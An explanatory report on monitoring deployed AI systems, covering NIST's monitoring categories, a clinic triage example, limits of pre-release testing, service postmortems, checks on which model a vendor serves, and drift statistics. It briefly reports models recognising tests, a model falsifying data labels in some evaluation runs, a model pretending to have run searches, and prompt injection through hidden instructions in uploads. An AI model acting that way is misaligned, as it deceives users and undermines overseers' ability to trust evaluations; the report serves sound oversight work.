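# Monitoring AI systems after deployment

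## What it means to monitor a deployed AI system

Monitoring a deployed AI system means measuring it while people use it, to learn whether it still works, what people ask of it and how its answers affect them. Engineers monitored ordinary software long before modern AI. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) dates the current practice to about 2008, when software teams were adopting DevOps, a way of working in which automated checks follow a program from its writing into live use. Those checks only partly carry over to AI. A payroll program given the same data computes the same payslip, but a language model may give different answers to the same question, and often nobody knows right away which is correct.

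Rao and colleagues also define deployment and monitoring in AI 800-4, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published after three workshops and a literature review. Deployment begins once a system is at least partly in operation, so a pilot with one nurse one morning a week counts. Monitoring is any measurement from then on, continuous or occasional, of the system and whatever interacts with it directly. The definition excludes statistics about the wider AI economy, such as how many firms have adopted the technology.

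A clinic's triage assistant illustrates what counts as an AI system. Patients describe their symptoms to the assistant in a chat window before they see anyone. It asks follow-up questions and proposes one of four levels of urgency, from "call an ambulance" to "look after yourself at home". A nurse confirms or changes the level. The clinic rents the assistant's language model from a vendor and adds written instructions, its own triage protocol, a link to the appointment book and a filter that blocks certain replies. The AI system is all of this together, including the servers.

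The vendor is the model's developer (the "provider" in EU law), and the clinic is the deployer, which uses the system. The vendor can monitor its servers and the traffic of all its customers, but it does not learn whether a particular patient ended up in hospital. The clinic can find that out but may not notice when the vendor changes the model.

### Evaluation, audit and incident response

Pre-deployment evaluation tests a model or system before release, mostly under controlled conditions. Monitoring uses some of the same techniques. If the clinic wrote 200 test cases before launch and reruns them every Monday afterwards, the Monday runs are monitoring under the NIST definition, even though the cases are the same.

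An audit, unlike monitoring, needs a claim or standard to check the system against. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) describes auditing as a way to assess what an organisation claims about the efficacy, safety and security of its system. The paper discusses the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that US courts used to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica showed that the tool wrongly marked Black defendants as high-risk more often than others. The developer replied that its scores were calibrated, meaning that a given score corresponded to the same reoffending rate in each group. Both sides could use the same data because they disagreed about what fairness required, so more measurement would not have settled the dispute.

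Auditors also differ in how much they can see. Vadlamani and colleagues distinguish internal teams with full access to the model and its training, outside firms and regulators with partial access, and independent researchers who can only send inputs and read outputs. The clinic has only this last kind of access to its vendor's model. How clearly auditing can be separated from monitoring is unsettled, and NIST's *New Report*, a summary page for AI 800-4, lists the relation between them among the open questions. Vadlamani and colleagues want audits to run continuously, as statistical checks on whether a live system breaks its constraints, which would make the two activities nearly the same.

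Incident response is the work that follows when something has gone wrong, such as switching a feature off, repairing it, and telling the people affected. Monitoring can alert people to a problem, and records of past incidents are monitoring evidence, but the response depends on someone having the authority and a plan. One participant in the NIST workshops complained that it was unclear what to do with the information once a monitor had found an anomaly.

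### Six dimensions, and how NIST's categories fit them

The clinic has six things to monitor. The first is functionality, or whether the assistant still does its job. Checking this requires ground truth, the correct answer to compare an output with. Here, the ground truth is how urgent the case really was, which a clinician can often determine from the patient's record some days later. The clinic can then calculate what share of true emergencies the assistant put in the top level and what share of minor complaints it put there by mistake. It can also compare each Monday's score on the 200 written cases with the baseline, the score from launch week.

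Monitoring operation means checking whether the service works reliably. This includes how long patients wait for the slowest 5% of replies, how many requests end in an error, and how often the link to the appointment book fails. An assistant can judge every case correctly and still fail a patient because a booking never reached the calendar.

To monitor inputs, the clinic can track the ages and languages of the people who write, the complaints they bring, and the share of messages unrelated to symptoms, such as those about parking or repeat prescriptions. A change in this mix, which statisticians call input drift, means the accuracy measured at launch may no longer apply.

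Useful measures of the system's outputs include the number of patients it assigns to each urgency level per day, the share of replies that name a drug dose although the instructions forbid it, and nurses' ratings of the clarity of a random sample of replies. The clinic can collect these figures without knowing how ill each patient was. If the number of patients advised to call an ambulance doubles one afternoon, the clinic can know by evening, well before anyone has established who was actually ill.

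Impact is the effect on people. The clinic would want to know how many of the patients whom the assistant told to stay at home went to a hospital within three days, and whether people who write in a second language wait longer than they did before. It would also want to know how often nurses overrule the assistant, though that rate is hard to interpret. A falling rate may mean that the assistant has improved, or that the nurses have stopped checking it.

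Security covers attacks and misuse. The clinic can count attempts to obtain another patient's record and how many succeed. It can look for uploaded letters with hidden instructions meant to redirect the assistant, a technique called prompt injection. It can also look for accounts that send dozens of near-identical symptom descriptions to find wording that gets a same-day appointment.

Inputs and outputs differ from the other four dimensions because they name the places where one measures. A burst of odd messages is an observation about inputs, but it may matter for security (someone is probing the system) or for functionality (a new group of patients has arrived). Rao and colleagues sort monitoring only by purpose, into six categories that they concede overlap. Most of these match a dimension directly. Human factors, which covers both the quality of what people receive and how they interact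 with the system, falls partly under outputs and partly under impact. Compliance has no measurements of its own. If a regulation required urgent advice to reach the patient within thirty seconds, the clinic would use the response times it already collects to prove compliance.

| Category in NIST AI 800-4 | Question behind it | Place among the six dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Functionality |
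| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Operation |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people and of high quality? | Outputs and impact |
| Security | Is it secure against attacks and misuse? | Security |
| Compliance | Does it meet regulations and directives? | A requirement that measurements in all six serve |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Impact |

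### Why tests before release cannot settle the matter

These measurements are worth a clinic's time because even good testing cannot show in advance how the assistant will behave. Testing finds faults with little effort, but it cannot cover several features of real use.

Real users send different requests from the ones testers write. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026), compared the company's usual tests with what its models later did in ChatGPT. One test uses difficult prompts from conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. On this test, GPT-5 and its successor GPT-5.1 both had a failure rate of 0.0 per cent for extremist content. In actual use, the rate rose from 0.1 to 2.0 per 100,000 replies between the two models. Among 13 cases where the real rate of some kind of disallowed content changed by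 half or more between models, the difficult prompts predicted the direction of change in seven, about as well as chance.

To make the test more realistic, Williams and colleagues then took real conversations with the previous model, removed identifying details, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. This method predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of the 13 cases, and most of the predicted rates were within two to five times the real ones. It is a considerable advance, and it uses records from an earlier deployment, so it is itself a product of monitoring. It badly underestimated one behaviour, in which GPT-5.4 used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real figure was 35.2. Across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the method did no better on average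 than assuming that the last model's measured rates would continue.

The same input can also produce different outputs. A language model assigns probabilities to the possible next fragments of text, and the software usually draws one at random, so two runs may diverge early and produce different answers. Suppose the triage assistant underrates one particular description of chest pain in 2 per cent of runs. A single test of that description will miss the fault 98 times in 100, and even fifty repetitions will miss it more than a third of the time. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the technical report that accompanied the model's release, reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, put GPT-6 Astra through a simulated research task 10,000 times. The model falsified data labels in 17 runs, a rate so low that a test of a hundred runs would most likely have found no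 cases.

Vadlamani and colleagues point out that users change their behaviour in response to what a system produces and find uses for the system that nobody planned. Patients may learn that saying "chest pain" gets them an earlier appointment. Nurses who checked every recommendation in the first month may check only one in five by the sixth. Testers can guess at these reactions, but the reactions only happen once people are using the system.

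Models and servers also change, as vendors release new versions and deployers rewrite their instructions. Williams and colleagues found that the typical misbehaviour rate varied more within the life of one model than between one model and the next, although they warn that changes to the model's standing instructions and other adjustments complicate the comparison. Much of their error in forecasting the calculator trick came from differences between the test environment and the live one. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the live environment, their worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21.

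A system that acts on the world is hard to copy exactly for testing. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes testing a customer-service agent on a hundred simulated conversations in under ten minutes, which caught failed tool calls and a faulty server configuration before they affected any customers. For safety, the tests used stand-ins for every tool that changes something, so they did not check response times, stored data or side effects. In the clinic's case, such a test would miss a fault that books two patients into one slot.

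The last difficulty is that models can often tell a test from real use. Nolan (2025) reported this of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *‘I think you’re testing me’*. Williams and colleagues measured it for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 by asking separate copies of the model to label transcripts as tests or real traffic. The copies labelled 98.9 to 100 per cent of conventional test transcripts as tests, compared with 5.38 per cent of real conversations, relying largely on obvious cues such as exam-style wording. Recognising a test does not prove that a model behaves differently in one, but it makes the result harder to interpret. The model may take more care because it expects to be graded, or less because it treats the setting as artificial.

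Newer models more often reason about being tested. OpenAI replayed more than 54,000 of its staff's coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra and found such reasoning in 9.6 per cent of them, compared with 2.8 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76 per cent in the original work. In Apollo's tests of GPT-6 Astra, the figure was between 41 and 51 per cent, depending on how long the model could reason, and Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence either way. GPT-6.2 Astra, which followed in November 2026, showed still more signs of awareness, according to the OpenAI system card quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

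The tests still have some value. Even when OpenAI excluded every task in which either model's reasoning mentioned a test, GPT-6 Astra drew about 57 per cent fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol. But this check can't exclude tasks where a model recognised a test without writing that down, and the comparison is stronger evidence of which model is better than of how often either will fail in use.

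### What a clean test proves

Even with representative prompts and a model that cannot recognise a test, the number of test prompts limits how low a failure rate testing can establish. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent test prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5 per cent and solving for p gives the highest rate that a clean result leaves plausible. Since ln 0.05 ≈ −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, the solution is p ≈ 3/n. So after n trials without a failure, one can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

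So if a system has no failures in 10,000 test prompts, its true failure rate may still be as high as 3 in 10,000. For an assistant that handles 5 million conversations a day, that would mean up to 1,500 failures a day. The true rate may also be far lower, or zero, but the developer cannot tell which from this test. To be equally confident of fewer than one failure a day, the developer would need 15 million prompts without a failure. At the clinic, with perhaps 200 conversations a day, a rate of 3 in 10,000 would produce about one failure every 17 days. That is too few for the staff to see a pattern, but the vendor could find it quickly in the pooled traffic of all its customers.

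The rule assumes that the prompts are a random sample of real requests. Hand-written tests are not a random sample, so 3 in 10,000 is optimistic for them unless the testers deliberately chose harder cases than users will bring. Larger samples help only up to a point. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of 1 million. At 5 million conversations a day, it would happen about once every two days. OpenAI added a similar caution to its GPT-6 Astra card six days after publication, saying that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

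### Which evidence answers which question

Live data avoid some of these limits because the requests are real and far more numerous, but no single kind of evidence covers all six dimensions. The clinic's server logs will show that a booking failed, but not that the patient got worse. Hospital records may show that the patient got worse without mentioning the failed booking. In the table, "main" marks evidence that bears directly on a dimension, and "partial" marks evidence that gives hints or needs support from other sources.

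| Kind of evidence | Functionality | Operation | Inputs | Outputs | Impact | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service logs and step-by-step traces | partial | main | partial | partial | – | partial |
| Statistical tests for drift | main | – | main | partial | – | – |
| Follow-up against later outcomes | main | – | – | – | partial | – |
| Analysis of conversation records | – | – | main | partial | partial | partial |
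| Checks on outputs and agent actions | partial | – | – | main | – | partial |
| Detection of attacks and misuse | – | – | partial | partial | – | main |
| Field studies and experiments | partial | – | – | – | main | – |
| Incident reports | partial | partial | – | partial | partial | partial |

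## Service logs, traces and postmortems

Operational monitoring starts with the service log, which has an entry for every request. When a patient writes to the clinic's triage assistant, the clinic's server forwards the message to the vendor's model. The server records the time, the model version it requested, the version of the clinic's own instructions, and settings such as temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are. When the reply arrives, the server adds the latency (how long the reply took), any error code, and the number of tokens, the word fragments that the model reads and writes. Vendors usually charge by the token, so the clinic can also use the count to calculate the cost.

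To answer one message, the assistant may look up the triage protocol, call the model, query the appointment book, call the model again and pass the draft through the filter. A trace joins the records of these steps. The first program to handle the message creates an identifier and sends it with every call it makes. Each step logs that identifier, its start and end times and the step that called it. An engineer who collects all entries with one identifier can see, for instance, that a patient waited nine seconds because the appointment book failed to respond for seven of them.

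The clinic chooses which values trigger an alert. Suppose the assistant makes 1,600 model calls a day and 0.5 per cent of them normally fail, or eight a day. If failures are independent, the daily count varies around eight with a standard deviation of √8, or about 2.8. An alert at 17 failures would go off by chance about once in nine months. An alert at 12 would catch smaller faults, but it would go off by chance about every nine days, and staff would soon ignore it.

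Service logs, traces and postmortems come from ordinary software and work well for ordinary faults. On 14 July 2026 a change to traffic routing crowded ChatGPT's web users onto a fraction of the available servers, and many could not sign in. According to OpenAI (2026), engineers reversed the change and service recovered in about 40 minutes. In Anthropic's *Degraded performance for Claude Fable 5.2* (2026), a status notice from 27 November, the announcement of a fix came six minutes after the first entry. "Degraded performance" there referred to failing requests, not to the quality of the answers.

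Outsiders can track outages too. According to Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026), Ookla analysed 3.72 million problem reports that US users filed on its Downdetector site. It counted 51 days of severe disruption across ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot in the first quarter of 2026, up from six a year earlier. A day is severe if a service receives more than ten times its own median number of reports. Claude accounted for 39 of the 51 days, but it had hardly any reports in early 2025, which lowers its median. Some of the rise may therefore reflect more users rather than worse service.

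### Faults that raise no alarm

A language model can also fail while all these measurements look normal, because the service returns the same success code for a wrong answer as for a right one. *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (2025) examined 929 bugs in the programs that run language models and found that over 35 per cent caused no crash.

*Ekka* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines 90 silent errors in vLLM and SGLang, two programs for running language models. The most common symptom, in 43.8 per cent of cases, was text that looked fine but scored worse on benchmarks. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 model scored nearly 30 per cent lower on a standard test when it ran on vLLM than on a reference program. Asked to price a sandwich order that came to $29, it answered $100. Developers took three months to find the cause. A setting that limited how far back the model could look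 in the text applied to every layer of the network instead of five in six.

Gu and colleagues automated the search with a tool that runs the faulty program beside a trusted one and compares their intermediate results, component by component. Some difference is normal because both programs round their numbers, so the tool divides the suspect program's error by the trusted program's rounding error. This ratio stays near 1 for healthy components, while for the faulty ones in the study it ranged from 3.1 to 1,093. On 17 real bugs, the tool's first suspect was correct 80 per cent of the time, at about $30 a case. Within a month it also found four new bugs that developers confirmed. But someone must first notice that the answers have got worse, and the tool needs a correct version to compare with.

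### Anthropic's three bugs

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs that overlapped in August and September 2025, and how hard such problems can be to notice in a service with millions of users.

The first fault began on 5 August, when Anthropic mistakenly sent 0.8 per cent of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for a coming version of the model with a larger context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. These requests got worse answers. On 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic spread its traffic sent many more requests to the wrong servers, and the share reached 16 per cent in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30 per cent of the people who used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong servers. Follow-up messages tended to return to the same server, so some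 users got a run of poor answers while others noticed nothing.

The second bug came from a faulty configuration that Anthropic deployed on 25 August to its TPUs, chips designed by Google. A speed optimisation occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. Some replies to English prompts contained Thai or Chinese characters, and some code had obvious syntax errors. The bug affected two Opus models until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September.

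The third bug surfaced after Anthropic fixed an older one. In December 2024 Anthropic found that its TPU software sometimes dropped the most probable next token. Some parts of the calculation used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit, so they could rank different tokens first. Engineers added a workaround. In late August 2025 they corrected the mismatch and removed the workaround, which had also been hiding a fault in a fast, approximate method of finding the top candidates. For certain batch sizes and model configurations, that method returned completely wrong results. The same prompt could succeed once and fail the next time, and the fault could appear or disappear depending on whether debugging tools were running. Anthropic confirmed the fault in Haiku 3.5 and saw matching complaints about Opus 3. It never reproduced the fault in Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there as well.

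Anthropic had been running benchmarks and safety evaluations, and had released changes to small groups of users first. The evaluations missed the damage partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so the final score hardly changes. Privacy rules also kept engineers from reading conversations that users had not reported. Each bug produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, which together looked like random variation.

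Averages over all traffic can hide a fault that affects only some answers. Suppose users mark 1 per cent of normal answers as bad and 3 per cent of faulty ones. If 0.8 per cent of answers are faulty, the overall rate rises from 1 to 1.016 per cent, which is too little to notice. If 16 per cent are faulty, it rises to 1.32 per cent, which would be visible in heavy traffic but would not reveal the cause. When complaints jumped on 29 August, Anthropic did not at first connect them with that day's routing change.

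User complaints exposed the bugs. In early August the complaints had looked like the usual mix of feedback, but by the end of the month they were frequent and persistent enough for Anthropic to investigate. Anthropic identified the causes on 12 September, according to its public status notice, *Model output quality* (2025). The fix for the routing bug had reached all of Anthropic's own platform by 16 September, six weeks after the bug began. Anthropic promised to run more sensitive evaluations continuously on the live servers.

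### Later postmortems

A month later OpenAI investigated complaints about Codex, its programming agent, although its headline metrics showed nothing wrong. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) explains how the team rebuilt the feedback command so that engineers could trace a complaint to the exact hardware that produced the answer. The team also trained models to predict whether users kept coming back, using the software version, server cluster, time of day and other logged details. Some older hardware did slightly worse on both measures, and the team removed it. A separate bug, which made answers switch language in mid-sentence, affected fewer than 0.25 per cent of sessions.

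Tibo found no single large cause. Part of the decline came from a change in use, as more sessions ran long enough for Codex to summarise the conversation and start afresh from the summary. Its accuracy fell each time it did this. An error log would not show the problem, because the feature was working as designed.

Anthropic had a second episode in spring 2026. This time the models and the servers were sound, and the faults lay in the product built around them. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes:

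- On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code because long waits made the program seem frozen. It restored the old default on 7 April, after users said they preferred better answers.
- On 26 March it began clearing old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for an hour. A bug repeated the clearing on every later turn, so the model lost track of why it was doing things. The fix came on 10 April.
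- On 16 April it told the model to keep text between tool calls to 25 words. It withdrew the instruction four days later, when a broader set of tests showed a 3 per cent drop on one evaluation.

The first change would have looked like a success on a dashboard of response times. The second got past human and automated code review, several kinds of testing and the company's own daily use. But it kept changing the requests, so they could no longer reuse stored work from earlier ones, and Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected. Token counts and cache use can therefore give early warning of a quality problem, if someone treats an unexplained rise in cost as a symptom.

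### Checking from outside which model is running

The clinic cannot inspect its vendor's servers, and the vendor may not be running exactly the model it advertises. Many companies sell access to the same open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. To save money, a host may quantise a model, which means storing its parameters with fewer digits. Some hosts disclose this. Cloudflare's *Smaller, faster, safer* describes compressing both the parameters and the working memory of two large Chinese models to fit them on its machines.

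Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, worked out how a customer could detect such changes from text alone. The customer sends the same prompts to the commercial service and to a trusted copy of the model, and collects several replies to each. The test then asks whether the two piles of replies could have come from one source. It measures how similar two replies are by counting the positions at which they have the same token or character. If S stands for average similarity, the distance between reference P and service Q is

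D = S(P,P) + S(Q,Q) − 2·S(P,Q).

D is near zero when replies are as similar across the two piles as within them. With similarities of 0.40 and 0.42 inside the piles and 0.35 between them, D is 0.40 + 0.42 − 2 × 0.35 = 0.12. To judge whether 0.12 is large, the customer can repeatedly shuffle all the replies into two random piles and recompute D. If fewer than 5 per cent of the shuffles reach 0.12, chance is an unlikely explanation.

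With ten replies to each of about 25 prompts, the test detected altered models 77.4 per cent of the time in the median case. It was much weaker at detecting a model stored in 16-bit instead of 32-bit numbers. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints (the addresses to which customers send requests) from nine providers, which offered four of Meta's Llama models. To be fair to hosts, they flagged an endpoint only if it differed from both the 32-bit and the 16-bit version, and 11 did. Each audit cost under a dollar. Some endpoints differed from Meta's published model as much as an entirely different model would. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the providers that passed, but according to the paper, no provider learned of the results before publication.

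A flagged endpoint differs from the reference but is not always worse. On a coding task with automatically marked answers, differences in D explained only about 39 per cent of the variation in accuracy gaps. The clinic could also use the test to compare a service with itself at an earlier date. It could save 250 replies at launch, collect another 250 every month and check whether the model had changed without notice.

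Later audits have turned to resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) audited "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to provide well-known models. It combined this test with a fingerprinting tool, which identifies a model by its characteristic answers. At one reseller, the services sold as GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 both differed from OpenAI's own. According to the paper, passing the test does not certify a service, because the test covers only the prompts the auditor sent.

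A dishonest reseller could also swap the model for only some requests. If it swaps a share ε of them, and a customer can detect each swapped reply with probability q, the customer needs about 3/(εq) queries (by the rule of three) to be 95 per cent sure of catching the swap. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) measured q in a test that replaced the 16-bit version of a small model with a 4-bit one. With a prompt that allowed many different answers, q was 0.42, so a customer would need about 72 queries to catch a reseller swapping 10 per cent of requests. With a prompt that allowed few, q was 0.06, barely above the false-alarm rate of about 0.05.

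The other difficulty is that honest providers differ from one another. Many add their own standing instructions, and *AgentProv* (2026) found that these cause text-based tests to wrongly flag honest providers for substitution. It proposes comparing which tools a model chooses in a given situation, since small changes to the instructions rarely alter that choice. This method caught all 630 substitutions in its trials. *API-TAIL* (2026) still tests text, but sets its threshold by running many legitimate configurations of the claimed model locally. Its false alarm rate was at most 6.9 per cent on each of 26 honest endpoints, and in 13 of 16 settings it detected a 10 per cent substitution at least 69 per cent of the time. At those rates, a positive result gives a customer good reason to question the provider, but an auditor who tested a hundred honest endpoints could expect to wrongly accuse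 up to seven.

### Split logs and uncounted costs

Rao and colleagues list only two problems specific to operational monitoring, compared with six for how people interact with AI systems. One of the two is that logs are scattered across organizations. The clinic has the record of what the patient typed, the vendor knows which server produced the reply, and the company behind the appointment book knows whether the booking went through. In Anthropic's routing bug, a customer's log would have shown the right model name for every request, because only Anthropic knew which servers had handled them.

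A shared format would let these companies join their records. In 2024, OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that already provides one for ordinary software, began drafting conventions for recording calls to language models. A format fixes the names of the fields, but vendors can still leave them blank or decline to share them. Participants in the NIST workshops still wanted standards that work across providers, and Rao and colleagues note that activity logs may contain personal data that a company cannot legally share without consent. When a system has many agents on different machines, communication delays also make it impossible to record every agent's state at the same instant.

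The second problem is that logs understate cost, because they record tokens and server time but miss much of the human work. If each of the clinic's 200 daily conversations costs two cents in model fees, the bill is $4 a day. If a nurse spends two minutes checking each recommendation, that adds 6 hours and 40 minutes of nursing time a day, which the vendor's invoices don't include.

### Right answers and outcomes

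Logs record how often people used the system, which most other evidence about AI failures does not. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, point out that records of failures rarely include this exposure, so they give the number of failures but not the rate. Ten bad bookings in a hundred attempts is a much higher failure rate than ten in a million. Logs also need version fields, because Pan and colleagues argue that evidence expires when the model, its instructions or its tools change. Without those fields, nobody can tell which configuration a measurement describes.

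A service log alone does not show whether an answer was right. Pan and colleagues describe a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure. The language model presents it as current, the technician follows it, and the repair goes wrong although no single component seems to have failed. The clinic's assistant could likewise tell a patient with appendicitis to rest at home, in two seconds and with no system error. A reviewer who read the conversation might spot the mistake, but the log alone would look the same as for a patient with a cold, and it would not record the patient's later operation at a hospital across town.

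## Statistical tests for changed inputs and falling accuracy

Someone must match the conversation with the hospital's record to learn that the assistant was wrong about the appendicitis. Statisticians call the ground truth for a single case its label. A label may never arrive, for instance if the patient gets better at home without seeking care. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes labels after deployment as often delayed, costly or entirely unavailable. Inputs are available immediately and in full, so much of the theory concerns how well inputs and a few labels can replace many labels.

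### Input drift and concept drift

Let x stand for what the system receives, such as a patient's message, and y for its label. The probability of meeting a particular pair splits into two factors:

p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x).

The first factor, p(x), describes how common each kind of input is, and the second, p(y | x), describes how likely each answer is to be correct for that input. Input drift is a change in p(x), for instance when a new housing estate brings the clinic many young families. Concept drift is a change in p(y | x), for instance when a new virus makes a mild cough a warning sign, so the same message needs a different answer.

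Dolin and colleagues add label shift, in which some conditions become more common but look the same in patients as before, like flu in winter. Real changes rarely fit this definition exactly. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, point out that an epidemic can make a disease more common while mutations and vaccines change its symptoms.

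A system's overall accuracy depends on the mix of inputs it receives and on how accurately it handles each type. If p(x) is the share of inputs of type x and a(x) is the share of those it answers correctly, overall accuracy is the sum of p(x) · a(x) over all types. Suppose a medical AI assistant judges 95 per cent of routine cases correctly, but only 70 per cent of hard ones, in which the patient already has another illness. If 80 per cent of cases are routine, its accuracy is 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 70 = 90 per cent. If the mix moves to 50/50, accuracy falls to 82.5 per cent, although the assistant handles each kind of case as well as before.

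### Comparing old and new inputs

The clinic can detect a change in the mix of cases without labels, using the same reasoning as the audits of commercial endpoints. A two-sample test estimates how often chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed between old and new inputs. Suppose 20 per cent of 1,000 cases at launch were hard, and 24 per cent of last week's 1,000 were. The standard error of that difference is about 1.9 points, so chance would produce a gap of 4 points or more, in either direction, about 3 per cent of the time.

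The right test depends on the data. For a single number such as age, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test finds the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the earlier and recent data. For whole messages, maximum mean discrepancy can measure the distance between the earlier and recent sets. Dolin and colleagues warn that tests on data with many dimensions need larger samples and may miss real changes.

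A statistically significant shift may be unimportant. The clinic's 4-point shift lowers accuracy by only one point. A vendor with 100,000 cases in each sample would detect a shift of 0.4 points, which lowers accuracy by a tenth of a point. Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a network on clean images of handwritten digits and then gave it distorted ones. Drawing a zigzag line across the digit did not consistently harm performance, but moving the digit within the frame did, though it looks like the mildest change to a person. A sensitive test on the images would have flagged both changes.

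Tests on inputs can also miss harmful changes, which is worse than raising false alarms. Under pure concept drift, p(x) stays the same, so these tests can't detect the drift. Two-sample tests also usually assume independent cases, and Pan and colleagues caution that streaming data often violate such assumptions. If one patient writes ten times in an evening, the test treats the messages as ten independent cases.

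### Estimating accuracy without labels

Reweighting estimates accuracy after the inputs change, without new labels. The clinic averages the accuracy it measured for each group at launch, weighting each group by its new share of cases, and gets an estimate of 82.5 per cent. If the inputs do not fall into clear groups, the clinic can weight each old labelled case in proportion to p_new(x) / p_old(x), so a kind of case that has become twice as common counts double.

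This is correct only while p(y | x) stays the same. If the assistant gets worse within a group, reweighting misses the fall entirely:

| Situation | Routine/hard mix | Accuracy on routine cases | Accuracy on hard cases | True total | Reweighted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | 80/20 | 95% | 70% | 90% | 90% |
| More hard cases | 50/50 | 95% | 70% | 82.5% | 82.5% |
| Worse on hard cases | 80/20 | 95% | 50% | 86% | 90% |
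| Both | 50/50 | 95% | 50% | 72.5% | 82.5% |

The old data must also cover the new inputs. If children start using the assistant and none did at launch, p_old(x) is zero for them and the weight is infinite. Podkopaev and Ramdas note that statistical guarantees for training with such weights then become uninformative, and accuracy estimates have the same problem. Even with full coverage, weighting makes the estimate noisier. If 40 of the clinic's 200 written test cases are hard, those 40 now get half the total weight, and the standard error rises from 2.0 to 3.7 points.

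For label shift, the clinic can estimate the true share of emergencies from the assistant's own verdicts. Suppose that at launch the assistant put 90 per cent of true emergencies and 5 per cent of other cases in the top level. If it now puts 9.25 per cent of all cases there, the true share π must satisfy 0.90π + 0.05(1 − π) = 0.0925, so π is 5 per cent. Dolin and colleagues discuss this method as Black Box Shift Estimation. It fails if emergencies have started to look different.

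The model's confidence is also evidence of its accuracy. A model is calibrated if, for example, it is right 80 per cent of the time when it gives its answer a probability of 80 per cent. The average confidence of a calibrated model therefore estimates its accuracy. If it is 95 per cent confident in 600 cases and 70 per cent confident in 400, about 85 per cent of its answers should be right. Unlike reweighting by group, this estimate can reveal a fall in accuracy within a group, provided the model becomes less confident. After concept drift, the model may be wrong more often without becoming less confident.

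Some label-free methods look for changes in errors, which are more useful to detect than changes in inputs. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) does this using only the incoming inputs. But Zhang, Cai and colleagues object in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) that guarantees without labels depend on calibration assumptions that are hard to check. When they gradually added noise to a stream of images, the true error passed the permitted limit at step 600, but a label-free monitor from 2025 never raised an alarm.

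### Baselines, thresholds and the price of labels

The clinic therefore needs some fresh labels, and the number depends on the size of the fall it wants to catch. To detect a drop from p₀ to p₁, it needs about

n = [(1.645 · √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 · √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]².

The factor 1.645 limits false alarms to 5 per cent in a one-sided test, and 0.842 gives an 80 per cent chance of catching a real drop of the chosen size. Detecting a drop from 90 to 85 per cent takes about 250 labels, and detecting a drop from 90 to 88 per cent takes almost 1,500. These figures assume that the 90 per cent baseline is exact. If the clinic must estimate the baseline as well, detecting the drop to 85 per cent takes about 540 labels from launch and another 540 now.

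Participants in the NIST workshops asked whether anyone had established baselines, and Rao and colleagues list baselines and thresholds among the gaps in functionality monitoring. Dolin and colleagues describe two kinds of threshold, a maximum drop from the baseline and a fixed minimum. With a permitted drop of 5 points and a minimum of 85 per cent, an assistant whose score falls from 97 to 90 per cent would exceed the permitted drop but stay above the minimum.

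If the clinic resets the baseline every quarter, the assistant can lose one point a quarter for two years without breaking a 5-point rule. An average can also hide a decline in one group. If accuracy on routine cases rises from 95 to 96.25 per cent while accuracy on hard cases falls from 70 to 65, the total stays at 90. Dolin and colleagues therefore recommend testing whether the pattern of right and wrong answers has changed across kinds of patients, even when the total has not. This test requires labels for each group.

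### Combining human and machine labels

A language model can label thousands of conversations cheaply, but it makes systematic mistakes. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a small set of human labels to measure those mistakes and subtract them. With N cases that have only a machine label g, and n further cases that have both a machine label and a human label Y, the estimate is

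θ̂ = (1/N) Σ g + (1/n) Σ (Y − g).

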